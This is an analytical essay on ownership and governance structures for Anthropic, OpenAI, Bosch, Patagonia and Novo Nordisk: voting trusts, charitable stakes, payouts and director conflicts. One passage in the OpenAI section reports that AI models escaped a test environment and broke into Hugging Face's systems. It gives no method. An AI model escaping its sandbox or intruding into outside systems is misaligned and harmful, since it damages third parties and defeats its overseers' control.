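The government did obtain one useful protection, a five-year warrant to buy up to another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. At a market price of $40, the government could buy about 240 million shares for half their value, a gain of roughly $4.8 billion at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. Those shareholders therefore have a financial reason to keep the manufacturing business, even though the government gave up most of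 its say in that decision.

### The founders' 80%

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stock. The prospectus describes these pledges as voluntary, revocable and not legally binding, and says their timing, amounts and recipients may change.

If all seven founders kept their pledges, they would give away 1.34 billion of their 1.68 billion shares and keep 336 million. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) gives a company value that implies roughly 18 billion shares, so the founders would own a little under 2% of Anthropic. At the offer price, each would hold shares worth about $4 billion.

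Class F would still give them 50.1% of the general vote. The votes on their remaining ordinary shares would bring their total to between 51% and 52%, down from about 57%. They could therefore give away more than $110 billion of stock without losing a vote on which they all agreed.

Some charities that receive shares might not get the votes that normally come with them. Rijo reports that two charities have given Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies, which let him vote their Anthropic stock. A charity with such an agreement may own voting shares, but in practice it has only a claim on money. If later recipients signed similar agreements, the founders' side would keep even more of its votes.

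With a stake of about 2%, the founders would lose less from diversion but would also be less reluctant to give. At $124.50 a share, the fund's first extra grant would be worth about $46 billion, and the founders' part of the cost would fall from roughly $4 billion to under $1 billion. A founder who sincerely intends to donate 80% may already think this way, since most of the cost would come from money they planned to give to others.

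Anthropic says that about 20% of its shares are committed to the public benefit, counting the founders' pledges, the fund and employees' donations. The fund supplies about 5 percentage points and the founders 7 or 8, so the employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts must make up most of the rest. About half of the staff take part, and the company matches their pledges with Class N stock. It issued about 59 million shares for this purpose in 2026, worth about $4.9 billion at the offer price. The 20% therefore includes both stock that Anthropic has already issued and promises that individuals can withdraw.

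### Terms that would strengthen the fund

The fund most needs managers who can say no to Anthropic. Delaware law allows an LLC agreement to give non-owners a veto over amendments. Anthropic could appoint two independent managers and require their consent to dissolve the fund, return its shares or amend the agreement.

Lenders have long used a similar device to keep a borrower's subsidiaries out of bankruptcy, but it can fail. In 2009 the shopping mall owner General Growth Properties replaced the independent managers of some subsidiaries shortly before putting those subsidiaries into bankruptcy. Some of the managers learned of their dismissal only afterward, and the court let the bankruptcies proceed. The fund's agreement should therefore require advance notice and a serious reason for removing an independent manager, and should let someone other than Anthropic choose the replacement.

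Anthropic could also put the fund's shares in a separate series within Class N. Delaware law gives a series its own vote on an amendment that harms it but not the rest of the class, so Amazon and Google could not approve such a change on the fund's behalf. But Delaware law also bars a company from voting its own stock through a subsidiary it controls, and the fund probably falls under that rule. The fund would have to become independent of Anthropic before it could safely rely on the series vote. Until then, a contract giving the independent managers a veto would be more reliable.

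A payout formula would stop the fund from holding its stock indefinitely. If the fund had to distribute 5% of its remaining shares each year, it would give away about 42 million shares in the first year and still have around 60% of its original holding after ten years. Anthropic could also owe the fund cash under a separate formula, such as a share of profit or revenue. In the first half of 2026, the company had about $16 billion of revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion, so a share of profit would have paid nothing, while 1% of revenue would have paid about $160 million. Revenue is harder to hide than profit, but Anthropic would owe a revenue-based payment even when it was losing money.

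The agreement should also include terms for late payments. At the 13% rate in Broadcom's notes, with interest added every quarter, a debt of $1 billion would grow to about $1.9 billion in five years. A warrant like the government's at Intel could protect the larger promise. For example, an independent charity might gain the right to buy 5% of Anthropic cheaply if the board dissolved the fund, which would make dissolving it expensive for every shareholder.

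Sale rights would let the fund raise money when the board paid no dividends. Anthropic could agree to prepare the legal documents for a public sale whenever the fund asked, or to buy back a set number of shares each year at the average market price. A right to join any large sale by the founders on the same terms would prevent the founders from selling at a high price while the fund had to wait. Buybacks are the least reliable of these options in a crisis, because Delaware law restricts them when a company's finances are too weak.

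None of these rights helps much if the fund can't tell whether Anthropic is complying. Rijo found that the public versions of Anthropic's supply and financing contracts leave out the price of chips, the revenue targets for Google's funding and several of the prices at which debt converts to stock. The fund could require Anthropic to show the full contracts to an independent auditor, who would keep the figures confidential but report any deal with a large shareholder that looked overpriced. The auditor should report to the independent managers, because the founders who run the fund also run Anthropic.

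## One body for the votes and another for the money

A few other companies give the votes to one public-minded body and most of the economic rights to another, an arrangement that resembles Anthropic's trust and its Public Benefit Fund. The German engineering company Bosch has divided its shares this way since the 1960s, and the American clothing company Patagonia since 2022. At the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk, by contrast, one foundation has most of the votes and a substantial minority of the economic rights.

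| Company | Who has the votes | Who has the rest of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch | A voting trust, with about 93% of the votes and almost no capital | A charitable foundation, with about 94% of the capital and no votes |
| Patagonia | A purpose trust, with all the votes and 2% of the stock | A charitable group, with 98% of the stock and no votes |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation, with 77% of the votes and about 28% of the capital | Other shareholders, with about 72% of the capital and 23% of the votes |

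### Why Bosch divided its shares

Robert Bosch, who founded the company in 1886 and died in 1942, wanted it to survive and his charitable work to continue. His will outlined three possible ownership structures, and his executors eventually chose the present one, according to stewards.gr. In 1964 his family, which then owned the whole company, began transferring it to nonprofit bodies. The family gave up almost all of its remaining 7.4% in a transfer announced in Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020). It kept 0.001% of the capital, which carries about 7% of the votes.

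The main recipient was the Robert Bosch Stiftung, a foundation that runs a hospital and funds work on education, peace and climate change. It transferred its votes to a partnership, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand ("industrial trust"). According to the foundation's *The Bosch Constitution*, it does not engage in corporate activity because it is a charity. Hans Merkle, then head of Bosch, argued in 1972 that the separation let the foundation work for the common good without calling the company's business practices into question. For example, the foundation can fund climate projects without having to decide whether Bosch should stop making parts for diesel engines.

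The split also protects the company from the foundation. To fund its programs, a charity with the votes could demand large dividends or sell Bosch to the highest bidder.

### Who chooses the voters

The trust's partners choose their own successors. Bosch's annual report for 2024, *Ambitions*, lists ten partners, including business leaders, professors and the founder's grandson Christof Bosch. Seven of them also sat on the company's supervisory board, which oversees management, and they held most of the seats not held by employee representatives.

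Two of the other partners were Bosch's chief executive, Stefan Hartung, and his deputy, Christian Fischer. The trust's managing partner, Stefan Asenkerschbaumer, chairs the supervisory board and used to be deputy chief executive. Managers therefore help choose the people who are supposed to oversee them.

The trust does act on some conflicts of interest. Bosch announced that Gerd Chrzanowski left the partnership in March 2026 because the retail group he manages increasingly competed with Bosch, and that Alexander Birken, from the Otto retail group, replaced him. Three months later, Hartung stepped down after only four and a half years as chief executive, and Fischer succeeded him. BÖRSE ONLINE carried a report that Hartung had left at his own request, although Bosch had extended his contract the previous autumn. Outsiders can't tell whether the trust had lost confidence in him.

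The foundation has no votes, but its trustees Christof Bosch and Matthias Madelung sit on the company's supervisory board, and Christof Bosch is also a member of the voting trust. These links help the foundation to be heard, but they also bring the company's views into the foundation, since the chair of its trustees, Christoph Kübel, is a former member of Bosch's management board.

### How much of the profit reaches the foundation

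Bosch keeps most of its profit. The figures below come from its annual report, its later key figures for 2025, the results in *Developing forward* (Hartung and Forschner, 2026), and the foundation's accounts (Robert Bosch Stiftung, *Jahresabschluss und Lagebericht 31. Dezember 2025*). The foundation receives each year's dividend in the following year.

| Business year | Bosch's result after tax | Total dividend | Foundation's part |
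|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €2,640 million | €170 million | €152 million |
| 2024 | €1,332 million | €186 million | €166 million |
| 2025 | Loss of about €400 million | €289 million | €258 million |

The foundation received less than 6% of the profit for 2023 and about 12.5% for 2024. Over the three years, it received €576 million of a total profit of about €3.6 billion, or 16%.

The foundation's income has been much steadier than Bosch's. Its dividend rose by 9% in 2024, when Bosch's profit halved, and by another 55% in 2025, when Bosch made a loss. The foundation's needs may explain the second increase. It planned to spend €166 million on construction at its hospital in 2026 and had agreed its dividend forecast with Bosch's management. A charity with a strict claim to a percentage of profit would have received nothing for 2025.

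However, the payments are small compared with what the foundation owns. Bosch had €48.4 billion of equity at the end of 2025, so a 94% stake had a book value of roughly €45 billion. The latest dividend was about 0.6% of that. Under the 5% annual payout rule for American private foundations, the foundation would have had to spend about €2.3 billion. It can't make up the difference by selling a few shares on the stock market, as Anthropic's fund could, because Bosch is not listed.

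The foundation acknowledges that it relies on the dividend for its grants. Its other investments cost about €298 million. At the end of 2025 it had no money in the bank, and its cash was a €38 million balance with Bosch, which is also its landlord. The foundation would therefore find it hard to sustain a long dispute with Bosch.

### Waiting for a larger dividend

Keeping profits in the company can eventually make the foundation richer, if the company invests them well. Suppose a company earns 100 in its first year, pays out a fraction *d* of its profits and earns a return *r* on whatever it keeps. Its profits, and therefore its dividends, grow at a rate of

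*r* × (1 − *d*).

If reinvested profits earn 8% a year, a company that pays out a tenth of its profits grows by 7.2% a year, while one that pays out half grows by 4%. If both start with profits of 100, their first dividends are 10 and 50. The first company's dividend takes about 53 years to catch up with the second's, and its owner waits about 71 years before having received more in total. If reinvested profits earn only 4%, the dividend takes more than a century to catch up.

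The Bosch foundation is old enough to have benefited from this kind of growth, but people who lose their jobs to AI in the next decade could not wait that long. A low payout also leaves later managers in control of more of the beneficiary's wealth, and they may invest it badly. Bosch has used its freedom to invest on a large scale, spending €7.9 billion on research and development in 2025, but it would probably have spent most of that even if its dividend had been twice as large.

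### Patagonia

Patagonia's founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave up ownership of the company in September 2022. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting stock, and the Holdfast Collective, which funds environmental work, received the nonvoting stock. In *Kicking off its next 50 years, the company is “going purpose”* (2022), Patagonia promises to pay out every dollar it does not reinvest as dividends to protect the planet.

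Patagonia paid Holdfast $50 million in 2022 and made another payment in 2023. By January 2024, organizations in the Holdfast network had given away more than $71 million, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Organikos' *Investing Patagonia’s Proceeds In Conservation* (2024). Briefly's *Three years in, Patagonia says its radical ownership model is paying off* reports that the company has paid Holdfast a total of $180 million since late 2022.

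That is about $60 million a year, or 2% of the company's $3 billion valuation in 2022 press reports. At the time of the transfer, the New York Times put Patagonia's annual profits at about $100 million. If profits stayed at that level, Holdfast has received around 60% of them, a far larger share than Bosch's foundation gets. But Patagonia does not publish its profits, so outsiders can't check the percentage.

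The promise covers only what is left after reinvestment, and the company decides how much to reinvest. Its directors could spend an extra $40 million a year on new shops without breaking the promise, and Holdfast would receive $40 million less each year and have no power to replace them.

Both bodies are currently tied to the same family. The purpose trust lets the Chouinards keep control of board appointments, according to the University of Manchester's *Profit for the planet*, and Fortune (2022) argued that they had given away the profits rather than the company. Inside Philanthropy's *How the Head of Holdfast Collective Is Giving Away Patagonia’s Profits* reports that Holdfast's director, Greg Curtis, spent more than eight years in Patagonia's legal department. People who know each other well and agree about the purpose have little need for formal protection. The arrangement will face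 a harder test when people who never worked with Chouinard have to choose between growing the company and paying a larger dividend.

### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has a majority of the votes because each of its shares carries ten times as many votes as the shares other investors can buy. Its statutes forbid it to sell those shares, so an outsider could not take over Novo Nordisk by buying shares on the stock market. An outsider could not take over Bosch or Patagonia either, as long as their trusts keep the votes.

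In 2025 the foundation used its power against Novo Nordisk's board. The company's share price had fallen by well over half from its 2024 peak, and competitors were taking sales from its weight-loss drug Wegovy. The board proposed adding a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted broader changes, according to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors*. The chair, Helge Lund, said the two sides could not reach a common understanding (Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk telegraphs board shake-up*).

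On October 21, the company called a shareholder meeting, and 24 days later Lund and six other directors had left the board. The only shareholder-elected director who stayed was Kasim Kutay, who runs the foundation's holding company. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, became chair of the company as well. Asianet Newsable pointed out that the foundation could not lose because it held 77% of the votes.

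The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital, so it has a strong reason to step in when the company is doing badly. If poor management costs shareholders $10 billion, the foundation loses $2.8 billion. In the same situation, Bosch's voting trust would lose almost nothing, and Bosch's foundation would lose a great deal but could not dismiss anyone.

The foundation's stake also helps the other shareholders get paid, because the foundation can't receive a dividend unless the company pays them the same amount per share. Novo Nordisk distributed about half of its 2024 net profit, so the foundation received roughly 14% of the profit on a 28% stake. Bosch's foundation received 12.5% on a 94% stake. Part of this difference arises because Novo Nordisk is listed on the stock market and has outside investors who expect dividends, and part because drug companies need fewer factories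 than makers of car parts.

Decisive owners can also make mistakes, and Sørensen now heads both the foundation and the company. BioSpace reports that he told investors the foundation did not want to keep such close control of the company permanently, and that he would stay for only two or three years. The new board may prove better than the old one, but it is too early to tell in its first year.

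### The research on foundation-owned companies

Most research on companies like these comes from northern Europe, especially Denmark, where the economist Steen Thomsen has studied them for three decades. They are rarer in the United States, partly because tax law generally stops a private foundation and its insiders from owning more than 20% of a company's voting stock.

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-owned companies listed in Denmark performed at least as well as other listed Danish companies, although economists might expect them to do badly because nobody in charge gets rich if they do well. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) studied a wider set of Danish companies and found that those owned by foundations borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived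 longer. Supporters of the model often cite Danish figures in which about 60% of foundation-owned companies lasted at least 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies.

Selection could explain much of this. Founders usually leave a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so businesses that fail early don't become foundation-owned. Suppose half of all companies earn 14% on their capital and half earn 6%, and a few founders donate companies from the better half to foundations. If foundation ownership then reduced returns by three percentage points, the donated companies would earn 11%, still more than the overall average of about 10%. A simple comparison would make foundation ownership look beneficial even though it reduced returns. Researchers can compare companies of similar size in the same industry, but they can't easily measure how promising a company was when its founder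 gave it away.

Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) avoided part of this problem in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* by comparing foundation-owned companies with each other. Among 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, they found better results where the foundation's board was more separate from the company's managers. The cause is uncertain, because well-run foundations may be more likely to keep that distance. But the finding counts against Bosch's practice of giving its top executives places in the voting trust.

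The Danish results support the claim that a company can compete for decades without owners who want to get rich. They are weaker evidence about sharing profits, because a company that keeps all its profits and gives nothing to charity has a good chance of surviving and would be expected to have little debt. Danish foundations also usually have both votes and a large economic stake, as Novo Nordisk's does, so their record can't show how well a charity does when somebody else has all the votes.

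### What each body can do to the other

When one body holds the votes and another receives the money, the voting body can't enrich itself by declaring a dividend, and the charity can't drain the company to fund grants. If the trustees of one body lose interest in the founder's purpose, the trustees of the other can object in public. The separation works only if the two groups of trustees are different people who don't owe their positions to each other. Anthropic has less separation than Bosch because the trust's chair and three of the company's founders are due to manage its fund.

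Bosch's trust and foundation still have very unequal powers. The trust can change the board that decides the foundation's income, while the foundation can do little to the trust beyond complaining or going to court. A voting body with no economic rights also loses nothing when a company keeps cash instead of paying it out, and its members may enjoy presiding over a larger business. Bosch's low payout could reflect these incentives, or a sincere belief that an engineering company needs large reserves.

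A minimum payout would make the charity less dependent on goodwill. If Bosch had been required to distribute a quarter of its combined profit for 2023 to 2025, it would have paid about €893 million in dividends instead of €645 million. The extra €248 million is about 1% of what Bosch spent on research and development over the same period. The rule would need to average profits over several years, or the charity would get nothing after a loss. The charity would also need the right to sue for the money and to veto any change to the rule, like the nonprofits that guard steward-owned companies.

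A formula should set only the minimum payout, because voluntary dividends are sometimes larger. For 2025, a formula based on a quarter of that year's profit would have given Bosch's foundation nothing, but the foundation received its largest dividend of the three years.

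## Votes and money held by one foundation: OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints the directors of the company that makes ChatGPT and also owns about a quarter of its shares. It therefore has both the votes Anthropic gives to its trust and the kind of stake Anthropic gives to its fund. Among the older foundation-owned companies, Novo Nordisk comes closest to this design.

### The October 2025 recapitalization

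OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Investors in the subsidiary could earn only a capped multiple of their investment, and profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit confined itself to charitable work. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have sued to block the plan. The following May, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in a letter that the nonprofit would instead control the new corporation and become a significant shareholder in it. The revised plan would still remove the profit caps.

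The deal closed on October 28, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. All share in the company's gains in proportion to their stock.

The Foundation's control comes from separate Class N stock, which lets it appoint directors. Anthropic's stock of the same name is nonvoting. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board.

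The Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics that includes lawyers from two AI policy organizations, put the stake at close to $200 billion. At OpenAI's June valuation of $852 billion, a 26% stake would have been worth about $222 billion, so new share issues have probably diluted the Foundation's stake to around 23%.

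Whether the exchange was good for the public depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. The nonprofit previously had about 2% of the ordinary equity, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). At a $500 billion valuation, that would have been worth $10 billion, plus the value of its right to profits above the caps. The new 26% stake is clearly better if OpenAI is merely a very successful company. But Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, describes a scenario based on the economist Anton Korinek's estimates in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, nearly all of that would have gone to the nonprofit. With an undiluted 26%, the nonprofit would get about $8 trillion and other shareholders almost $23 trillion.

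### The warrant

The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The number of shares depends on how far the price exceeds a set level when the warrant expires in 2040, but OpenAI has not published the formula. *Obsolete* cites a report in The Information that the warrant could bring the Foundation shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI were valued at $5 trillion.

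The Foundation receives extra shares only if OpenAI's share price rises tenfold over the 15 years. The company would then have to be worth $5 trillion, ten times its valuation at closing, if its share count stayed the same, or $7.5 trillion if the count grew by half. A ninefold rise in the share price would bring the Foundation no extra shares, whereas Anthropic's fund could receive its first grant after a rise of 50%. But the Foundation can enforce its right to the shares, while Anthropic's board can refuse every grant.

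Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed when the public might need caution. The strength of that incentive depends on the date. If only the price at expiration counts, a three-month delay in 2027 would hardly affect the warrant unless a competitor permanently took OpenAI's customers. The same delay in 2040, with the price just above the threshold, could make the warrant worthless to the Foundation.

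### Who can remove the directors

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its recapitalization, and each obtained written commitments in return. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation "the sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors, but only "the power and authority" to remove them. The commitments listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) make the same distinction.

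The Foundation's power to remove directors is not described as "sole" because shareholders can remove them too. Not For Private Gain reports that the company's charter allows removal by a two-thirds shareholder vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. OpenAI's account mentions only that the Foundation can replace directors at any time.

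A vote to remove directors would be hard to win against the Foundation. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, the other side needs about 90% of the remaining votes. The Foundation and Microsoft could therefore block a removal together. If a removal did succeed, the Foundation would still choose the replacements. But directors who want to stay on the board have some reason to care what the largest investors think, and Not For Private Gain predicts that those investors will target directors who seem too devoted to the mission.

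OpenAI also made its chief executive harder to dismiss. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors to approve a dismissal, according to trial evidence reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Previously a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough, and four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. The company's board now appears to have eight nonemployee directors, so a dismissal would take six votes. A majority of the Foundation's board could get around the rule by replacing company directors who opposed a dismissal, but most of the Foundation's directors would be voting on their own seats or those of close colleagues.

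### Giving up control

The Foundation's power over the company lasts only as long as it holds OpenAI's Class N stock. Under the California agreement, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the stock, "if ever." Until then, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its governance guidelines or its stated mission
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock, or create most other kinds of stock that vote on directors
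- change the charter or bylaws in a way that singles out Class N for harm

These vetoes give the Foundation most of the powers of a golden share and make a hostile takeover nearly impossible. A buyer who acquired every share except the Foundation's would own three-quarters of OpenAI but could not appoint any directors. The company can still issue Class B common stock to pay for acquisitions without approval, so the vetoes protect the Foundation's voting control better than its economic stake.

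A friendly buyer could offer the Foundation more than it could offer Anthropic's trust. A bid 50% above the $852 billion valuation would add about $111 billion to the value of a 26% stake. The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission, so they could not simply take the highest price, but they might sincerely conclude that a large enough endowment would serve the mission better than continued control.

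California's attorney general must receive at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material reduction in the rights of Class N. The notice must include all material facts, and the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The clause does not mention giving up the stock, although doing so would almost certainly change who controls the company. The attorney general can't veto a deal under this clause, and would have about three weeks to investigate and persuade a court to stop it.

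Still, this gives the intended beneficiaries an outside official who can sue on their behalf, which Anthropic's fund lacks. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes the concessions as ensuring that charitable assets go to their intended purpose. It is less certain how hard the states would fight. The California agreement also commits OpenAI to keep both headquarters in the state and emphasizes the jobs and taxes the company brings, and an elected official may not want to risk those.

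### When the mission comes first

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. The Foundation's directors must always act for that mission. The company's directors must put the mission first only on safety and security issues, where they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders." On other issues, they follow the usual balancing rule for a public benefit corporation.

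A decision about dividends, donations or the price of a contract is therefore normally a balancing decision. If the company's directors kept $10 billion for expansion instead of paying it out, the mission-first rule would not help anyone who wanted the money. The Foundation could replace the directors, and an attorney general could ask why it hadn't done so, but neither could identify a fixed sum that the company owed.

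Safety decisions go through the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and is only an observer on the company's board. The committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Kolter testified in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee has real power, but outsiders don't know what those delays cost, so they can't tell how the committee would act when a great deal of money was at stake.

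### A delay that costs $100 billion

Suppose the committee wants to hold back a model for six months, and the delay would permanently reduce OpenAI's value by $100 billion. With a 26% stake, the Foundation would lose $26 billion of its charitable funds, more than the $25 billion it has committed to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Anthropic's trust would lose nothing from a similar delay at Anthropic.

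Owning shares is not always a reason to favor a quick release, because an accident could also damage the company. Suppose releasing the model now carries a 10% chance of an accident that would cost OpenAI's shareholders $400 billion and everyone else $2 trillion, and the delay would remove that risk.

| Expected cost | Release now | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| All OpenAI shareholders | $40 billion | $100 billion |
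| The Foundation's part of that | $10.4 billion | $26 billion |
| Everyone else | $200 billion | None |

Delay would cost $100 billion overall, compared with $240 billion for releasing the model. But the Foundation's endowment would be worth $15.6 billion more if the company released it. On these figures, shareholders gain from waiting only if the chance of an accident is above 25%, while society as a whole gains if it is above about 4%. Between those two levels, delay would serve the Foundation's mission but hurt its investments.

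The mission-first rule bars directors from considering shareholders' money, which in principle includes the Foundation's. However, a director could argue that $26 billion of medical research benefits humanity and is therefore part of the mission. Directors who accepted this argument would count the Foundation's $26 billion but ignore the $74 billion that other investors stood to lose. The California agreement does not address this point. A short written policy excluding the Foundation's endowment from consideration in safety decisions would remove the ambiguity.

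An incident in 2026 raised doubts about how well the mission-first rule works. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's September review, OpenAI staff had on June 27 linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required." After the models crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed cybersecurity tests three days later. The review rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with that rule.

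The review doesn't establish that money influenced those decisions, and carelessness would explain them just as well. It also doesn't establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation, and in August the company announced new safeguards and steps to slow its model training.

### What the Foundation gains from owning shares

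In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs both boards, makes OpenAI's case for combining control and ownership. He argues that the more the company succeeds, the more money its nonprofit will have for philanthropy. A foundation with both control and ownership also needs no separate body to represent it. If OpenAI were badly run, the Foundation could replace the company's board, which Bosch's foundation cannot do at Bosch.

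The money also helps the Foundation challenge the company. The Foundation began 2025 with only about $14 million, which would not have paid for a long legal fight with a major technology company. It could now afford its own lawyers, accountants and safety researchers. The California agreement requires the company to provide, free of charge, the staff, research and AI models that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

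OpenAI says it shares directors between the boards "to avoid fragmented governance." A director who attends the company's meetings can see its forecasts and contracts, and doesn't have to rely on executives to pass on bad news. This is an advantage over 2023, when the nonprofit's directors had votes but little information.

Owning shares should also make the Foundation better at preventing diversion than a trustee with none. The diversion formula implies that a 26% owner who cares only about money would refuse any private gain that cost shareholders more than about four times the gain. If a supplier overcharged OpenAI by $1 billion, the Foundation would lose about $260 million that it could have given away.

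However, the loss would fall on the Foundation and not on its directors personally. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal, lists a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and fellow director Adam D'Angelo hold equity. It also reports that Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI. The prices may be fair. But if Cerebras overcharged by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $260 million while two of its directors stood to gain through their shares. The Foundation would have to rely on directors without such interests to object.

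### Nine people on both boards

The Foundation has 11 directors, and nine of them also sit on the company's board. Kolter was the only one who did not until September 9, 2026, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board. His appointment met the attorneys general's requirement for a second Foundation-only director about six weeks before the deadline.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, so he is not an obvious choice for a board that wanted to avoid criticism. He also joined the safety committee. But two directors are a minority on a board of 11, and they would need four of the nine shared directors to vote with them to replace anyone at the company.

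Not For Private Gain argues that the power to appoint and dismiss directors means little if the people using it are loyal mainly to the company. It would then mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The shared directors must take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps deliver it. Training may help a director notice a conflict, but it doesn't provide a second person to argue the other side.

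Altman has proposed that AI companies give 5% of their equity to a US sovereign fund. If OpenAI issued new shares, every owner would contribute, and the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 24.7%. If the Foundation gave its own shares, its stake would fall to 21%. At the June valuation, the first method would cost the Foundation about $11 billion and the second about $43 billion. The second would save the other shareholders the difference. Nine people would have a duty to the Foundation to keep its cost down and a duty at the company to consider the other investors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the shares would not come from the nonprofit.

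Smaller conflicts can arise over ordinary grants. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain points out that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to support it with company money. When a charity pays for something its company would otherwise have bought, it gives part of its endowment to the company's shareholders.

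The Foundation has also been slow to use its resources. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, although it had its new stake for only the last two months. In March 2026 it made its first full-time hires and announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, which is about 0.5% of $200 billion. The 5% rule for private foundations, which doesn't apply to the Foundation, would require about $10 billion. By September it still had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor testified at the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety."

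The September review rates several of OpenAI's commitments under the agreements as met, including the Foundation's control through Class N, and presumes that others are. It rates OpenAI as potentially noncompliant on three: the mission-first rule, the resources available to the Foundation, and the independence of the company's directors. It rates OpenAI's measures to protect teenagers as partially compliant, and it found no public confirmation that three required board committees exist. OpenAI had also not yet published its first annual report on the mission, which was due in the autumn. Most of the critics' complaints concern powers that the Foundation has but may not be using, a problem that more votes or shares would not fix.

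### A listing and the option to sell

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but said it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In its September review, Not For Private Gain cites reports of a listing in 2027 or sooner and asks OpenAI to confirm that Class N's powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would continue after a listing. Aguilar and Bracy, whose coalition of more than 50 organizations has written to the Securities and Exchange Commission, also want the company to explain the risks to investors. Shareholders would own part of a company whose controller may have to put its mission ahead of the share price.

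A listing would make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares, fund grants and invest the rest elsewhere. If it sold half its stake, the $100 billion delay would cost it $13 billion instead of $26 billion, and the proceeds would not fall in value with OpenAI. The Foundation would keep Class N and its power to appoint the board. But its loss from a $1 billion overcharge would also halve, to $130 million, and removing a director would take about 77% of the other shareholders' votes instead of 90%.
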